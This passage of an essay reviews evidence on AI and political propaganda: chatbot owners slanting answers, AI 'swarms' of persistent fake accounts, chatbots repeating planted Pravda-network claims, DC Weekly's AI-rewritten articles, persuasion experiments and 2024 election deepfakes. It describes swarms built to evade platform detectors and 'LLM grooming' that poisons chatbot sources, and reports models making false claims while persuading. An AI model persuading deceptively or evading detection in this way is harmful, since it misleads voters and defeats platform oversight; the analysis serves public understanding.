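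The other half of the 2026 essay is about power. Hours before Trump announced the capture of Nicolás Maduro, users of X were asking Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, why America was bombing Venezuela. Marcus and Beres argue that the people who control such products "now have a greater ability to manipulate how events are reported" (quoted in beSpacific's *the information war will be fought through chatbots*). Their examples include Grok's false claims about a "white genocide", its aggressive posts in support of Musk, and the pictures of racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini produced because it had been instructed to favour diversity. The Gemini case shows that a company's instructions shape what users get, though it looks more like a blunder than propaganda.

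This is a stronger reply to the sceptics than the appeal to chaos. The owner of a popular chatbot doesn't need to find an audience, because millions of people already come to the chatbot with questions. Simon and Altay conceded in 2025 that they couldn't rule out a company manipulating its own system, though they expected all but the subtlest attempts to provoke a backlash. Outsiders can sometimes reach that audience too. Werdmuller's *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited one man's AI-built website in 22 per cent of its answers about the election. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes Google's and Microsoft's tools repeating a Russia-linked falsehood.

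It also differs from the argument Marcus made in 2023, when he feared outsiders with cheap models and called the unreliability of those models a virtue for propagandists. But an owner who wants to slant the news needs a chatbot that is right often enough for people to believe its false answers.

### From cheap text to swarms

Later that month, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) appeared in Science, with Marcus as one of its 22 authors. In the paper, a swarm is a group of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt as people respond. It needs little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older botnets mostly repeated the same message on a schedule, which made them easier to detect.

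Several of the mechanisms they describe would bypass the limits the sceptics assume. Swarm accounts could join a community, learn its slang and concerns, and gain followers over months, which would give them an audience without advertising. They could also make a view look popular, and people judge what to believe partly by what others seem to believe. A crowd's combined judgment is useful only if its members judge independently. Suppose 100 people independently estimate the size of a rally, and each is typically wrong by 1,000. Their average will typically be wrong by only about 100, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. If one operator controls all 100 accounts, the average is no better than a single guess, though it looks like the view of a crowd.

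Two other mechanisms work with almost no human audience. A swarm could harass a journalist or an election official until they withdrew from public life, and only the target would have to read the messages. Propagandists could also fill the web with text for other AI systems to learn from, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". Schroeder and colleagues think the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network already does this, because it copies articles across hundreds of sites that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. If they are right, Simon and Altay's premise that people must see a falsehood still holds, but people may see it later, in a chatbot's answer, without knowing where it came from.

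Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts and on how people respond. People may move to smaller communities or rely more on verified outlets. The paper has evidence for some of the parts, such as deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns and laboratory studies of persuasion, but gives no example of a complete swarm that has changed a country's politics. Simon and Altay note that platforms have frequently detected large influence operations, but Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to evade the older detectors by posting at irregular times and in varied styles.

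Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination, whatever the accounts are saying, and want stronger proof that an account belongs to a real person, with anonymous posts still allowed. Unlike Marcus's earlier penalties and detectors, these proposals don't need anyone to decide what is false. Marcus had made a similar proposal in December 2022, calling for mandatory bot-resistant anonymous authentication, but he left it out of the essay's three remedies.

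Schroeder and colleagues also concede that the 2016 Twitter operation by Russia's Internet Research Agency, the best-known troll farm, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, which bears heavily on the 2023 essay. 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) reported these findings in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, and also found that the people most exposed were strong Republicans. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, so it may not have failed entirely. They attribute its limits partly to the cost and slowness of human staff, which AI could overcome.

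That explanation may be right, but the result also fits the sceptics' account. If the audience was mostly committed partisans, faster and cheaper staff might only have sent more posts to people who already agreed.

In 2022, Marcus had used Russian troll farms as his benchmark. If the best-known of them had no detectable effect on votes, a cheaper copy gives little reason to fear for an election. The argument in the Science paper on swarms depends on a more capable operation, one that can win and keep an audience. Marcus did consider distribution in his 2023 essay, which mentioned "armies of ever more sophisticated bots", but he didn't explain how the bots would get people to listen. The Science paper explains how they could, using memory, planning and coordination that the text generators in his 2023 examples mostly lacked. It therefore defends his broad worry about automated propaganda but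 replaces the argument that cheap text was enough to justify it. Simon and Altay could be right about cheap text even if Schroeder and colleagues are right about swarms.

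## Evidence on reliability, scale, persuasion and elections

When the essay appeared, Marcus and his critics argued mostly from what seemed plausible. Researchers have since measured how often chatbots get facts wrong, collected nearly everything that a Russian-linked website published before and after it adopted AI, and run persuasion experiments on tens of thousands of people. Narayanan and Kapoor have examined how people used AI in the 2024 elections.

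### Errors and guesses

The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions. A model gains points for right answers, loses points for wrong ones and loses nothing by declining to answer, so it scores zero if it is wrong as often as it is right. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score on the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54 out of 100. The firm had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger than the scores suggest.

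The firm also publishes a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model didn't get right, this is the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, and Carbon's is 11 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, 68 per cent, but its lower overall score of 46 implies that it answers about 22 per cent wrongly. Carbon's scores imply that it gets about 59 per cent right and only 4 or 5 per cent wrong, so Claude Fable 5.1 gives several times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

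The comparison fits Kalai and colleagues' 2025 explanation that developers' tests reward guessing. A ranking by right answers alone would put Fable 5.1 first and ignore the 22 errors. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because they think adding separate tests for hallucination won't be enough. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right loses 0.8 points on average, so a model scores higher by answering "I don't know".

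These are hard questions that test what a model remembers, so the error rates don't carry over to ordinary use. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact came closer to testing ordinary use in 2026, when it asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some gave outdated figures as current, or described a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

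In December 2023 Marcus suggested that the technology might be reaching a plateau, but later models have kept improving, and not only on tests of factual recall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. Models do still make things up, as Marcus predicted.

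### Planted propaganda

Chatbots can also repeat falsehoods planted for them to find. McKenzie Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, which rates news sites and tracks false claims, describes a test of this in *AI and Data Voids* (2025). In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots with claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time, often citing the network's own articles.

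Marcus co-wrote an article about the network that July. The network is a much better example of unreliability helping a propagandist than the vaccine text in his 2023 essay, which came from a user asking ChatGPT for disinformation. In the network's case, the user asks an honest question and gets the propagandist's answer.

The chatbots did well on subjects that many news organisations had covered. All but one correctly blamed Russia for the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha; the exception, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, gave China's official position. They did worse on obscure claims, such as the invented death of a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen, which several repeated. Blocking the network's sites wouldn't solve this, because by May some chatbots had stopped citing them but repeated Russian falsehoods from other unreliable sites.

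NewsGuard (2025) reported that in August 2025 leading chatbots spread false claims about the news 35 per cent of the time. A year earlier the figure was 18 per cent, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), but chatbots then declined to answer 31 per cent of the questions. By August 2025 they declined none. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from about 26 per cent to 35 per cent. Roughly half of the overall increase may therefore come from chatbots answering questions they would once have refused.

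Results from 2026 are somewhat better, at least in English. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that 11 AI tools, tested on ten false pro-China claims, repeated them 24 per cent of the time in English and 33 per cent in Mandarin. With only ten claims, a single one that fooled every tool would add ten points to the rate, so small differences mean little. In August, another NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk such claims 53 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for ten Western ones. The Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss the subject, which doesn't spread the false claim but leaves the user uninformed.

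Later that month, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported an experiment run with NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly pushed back against foreign states' false narratives. The AI summaries above search results did less well but still pushed back more often than not. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57 per cent of chatbot responses about global conflicts. However, the foundation measured how often chatbots cite state-aligned media, which they can do without repeating a falsehood, for example by citing Russian state media for what the Kremlin announced.

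NewsGuard sells a product meant to stop chatbots repeating such claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its audits also start from claims already known to be false, so they give a fair idea of what happens when someone asks about one of those claims, but not of how many people ask.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence on scale comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected a nearly complete record of its posts before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year.

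Until 20 September 2023 the site copied articles word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, changing little except the name of the outlet. The operators then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, which made the wording original, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere. They revealed this by accidentally publishing some of the model's notes, one of which described the article above it as favouring Republicans and Trump and showing Democrats and Biden in a negative light.

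After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. This estimate is cautious because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that drop as the baseline.

To see whether quality had suffered, they recruited 880 American adults to read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible whether the articles came from before or after the switch.

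Wack and colleagues also conclude that AI broadened the site's range of subjects, but their main measure doesn't quite show this. They used software to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of the mixture, which is zero for a single-topic article and rises as an article covers more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which means individual articles became more mixed. A site could publish single-topic articles on all 28 topics and still score zero. A separate analysis does show that the subjects changed, with much more about guns and crime, even after allowing for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

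The operators may have changed other things in September 2023 as well, so Wack and colleagues can't be sure that AI caused the whole increase. They also counted articles, not readers. Before DC Weekly used AI, it stole its text and so paid almost nothing for it. The model let the site take an article from Fox News, give it the desired slant and reword it so that a search for its sentences would not lead back to the original.

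Most of this material probably served as a backdrop. The site's real purpose was to make more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, look like normal newspaper reporting. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one story's claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Both sides of the argument can use this case. The volume of AI text helped the site look legitimate, as Marcus might have expected, but the yacht story reached a large audience because well-placed people wanted to share it.

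DC Weekly is also relevant to the test that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed in March 2023, when they knew of no documented malicious use of language models outside research. A clear case was public within nine months, though its operators used OpenAI's technology rather than Meta's leaked model. In August 2025, an investigator at Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, told Axios that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for "a lot more firms" to sell influence operations (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). This is an informed opinion, given without a count of such firms.

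### Persuasion by conversation

Narayanan and Kapoor had thought that personalised conversation might persuade people where mass-produced text would not. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this on 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 language models that argued for a set position, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

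The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points. Conversation moved opinion about 3 points more than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model. The message alone moved readers by about 7 points, though they had been paid to read it. A month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Personalisation had little effect. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point of persuasion on average. The most persuasive of eight strategies was telling the model to provide facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But the same instruction made some models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

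When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. This directly tests Marcus's remark that unreliability is a "virtue" for propagandists. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, and a propagandist with a more accurate model would probably lose nothing.

Another of their results supports Marcus's argument. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With this help, a small, freely available model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could run a model of that size privately, where no company's safeguards would apply.

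Hause Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied support for real candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025). In their American experiment, 2,306 participants talked to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Harris supporters moved between 1.5 and just over 2 points towards Trump, depending on the account. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland. David Rand, who worked on this study and Hackenburg's, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. About a third of the American shift remained weeks later, according to Petrova's *AI can change political opinions* (2025).

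In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, but the models still beat them by 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap, but slowing the AI to human typing speed and limiting its messages to about 50 words did. The unrestricted models wrote nearly 300 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted ones.

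Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. They were about as likely to think they had been lied to when a persuader's claims were accurate as when they were inaccurate.

When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the models' influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the influence of human persuaders was no longer detectable. An effect of 1.9 points from a single chat is still notable, but it is a change on an opinion scale, not a change in votes.

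The bigger difficulty is getting people to have the conversation at all. The conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers. Nature Asia points out that participants in the Nature study knew the AI would try to persuade them, which might have made them more guarded than the targets of a covert campaign. But those targets could also leave the conversation. These experiments weaken Simon and Altay's claim that AI-made falsehoods would fail to persuade the people they reached, but barely affect their point about reaching people.

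### The 2024 elections

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case of AI use in the 2024 elections that WIRED had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Candidates had used AI to translate speeches, for instance, and journalists in Venezuela had used AI presenters to avoid government retribution. The 39 also include chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, so a case can be harmful without any intent to deceive.

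For each of the other 39, they estimated what the same content would have cost without AI, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. In their best-known example, a robocall imitated Joe Biden's voice and told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, but the caller could have hired an impersonator instead. Many propagandists didn't use AI at all. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued misinformation about the American election, found that cheap fakes, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut footage, were seven times as common as AI-made content.

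Interviews with people who make or combat propaganda support a similar conclusion. *Generative Propaganda*, a study of India and Taiwan that shares its title with the DC Weekly paper, found that Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade rather than deceive. They often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

This is good evidence that the feared wave of deepfakes did not decide the 2024 elections, but weaker evidence about Marcus's concern, which was covert text in enormous quantities. WIRED's list contains only cases that somebody noticed, mostly audio or video. An operation like DC Weekly could publish thousands of rewritten articles and appear on such a list once or not at all. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have many gaps, but note that a similar German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period has only 133 entries.

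Their cost estimates have a related weakness, because they cover only one item at a time. A few hundred dollars is a trivial amount for one fake video, but ten thousand different ones at that price would cost millions. Whether anyone would benefit from that many still depends on how widely they could be distributed.
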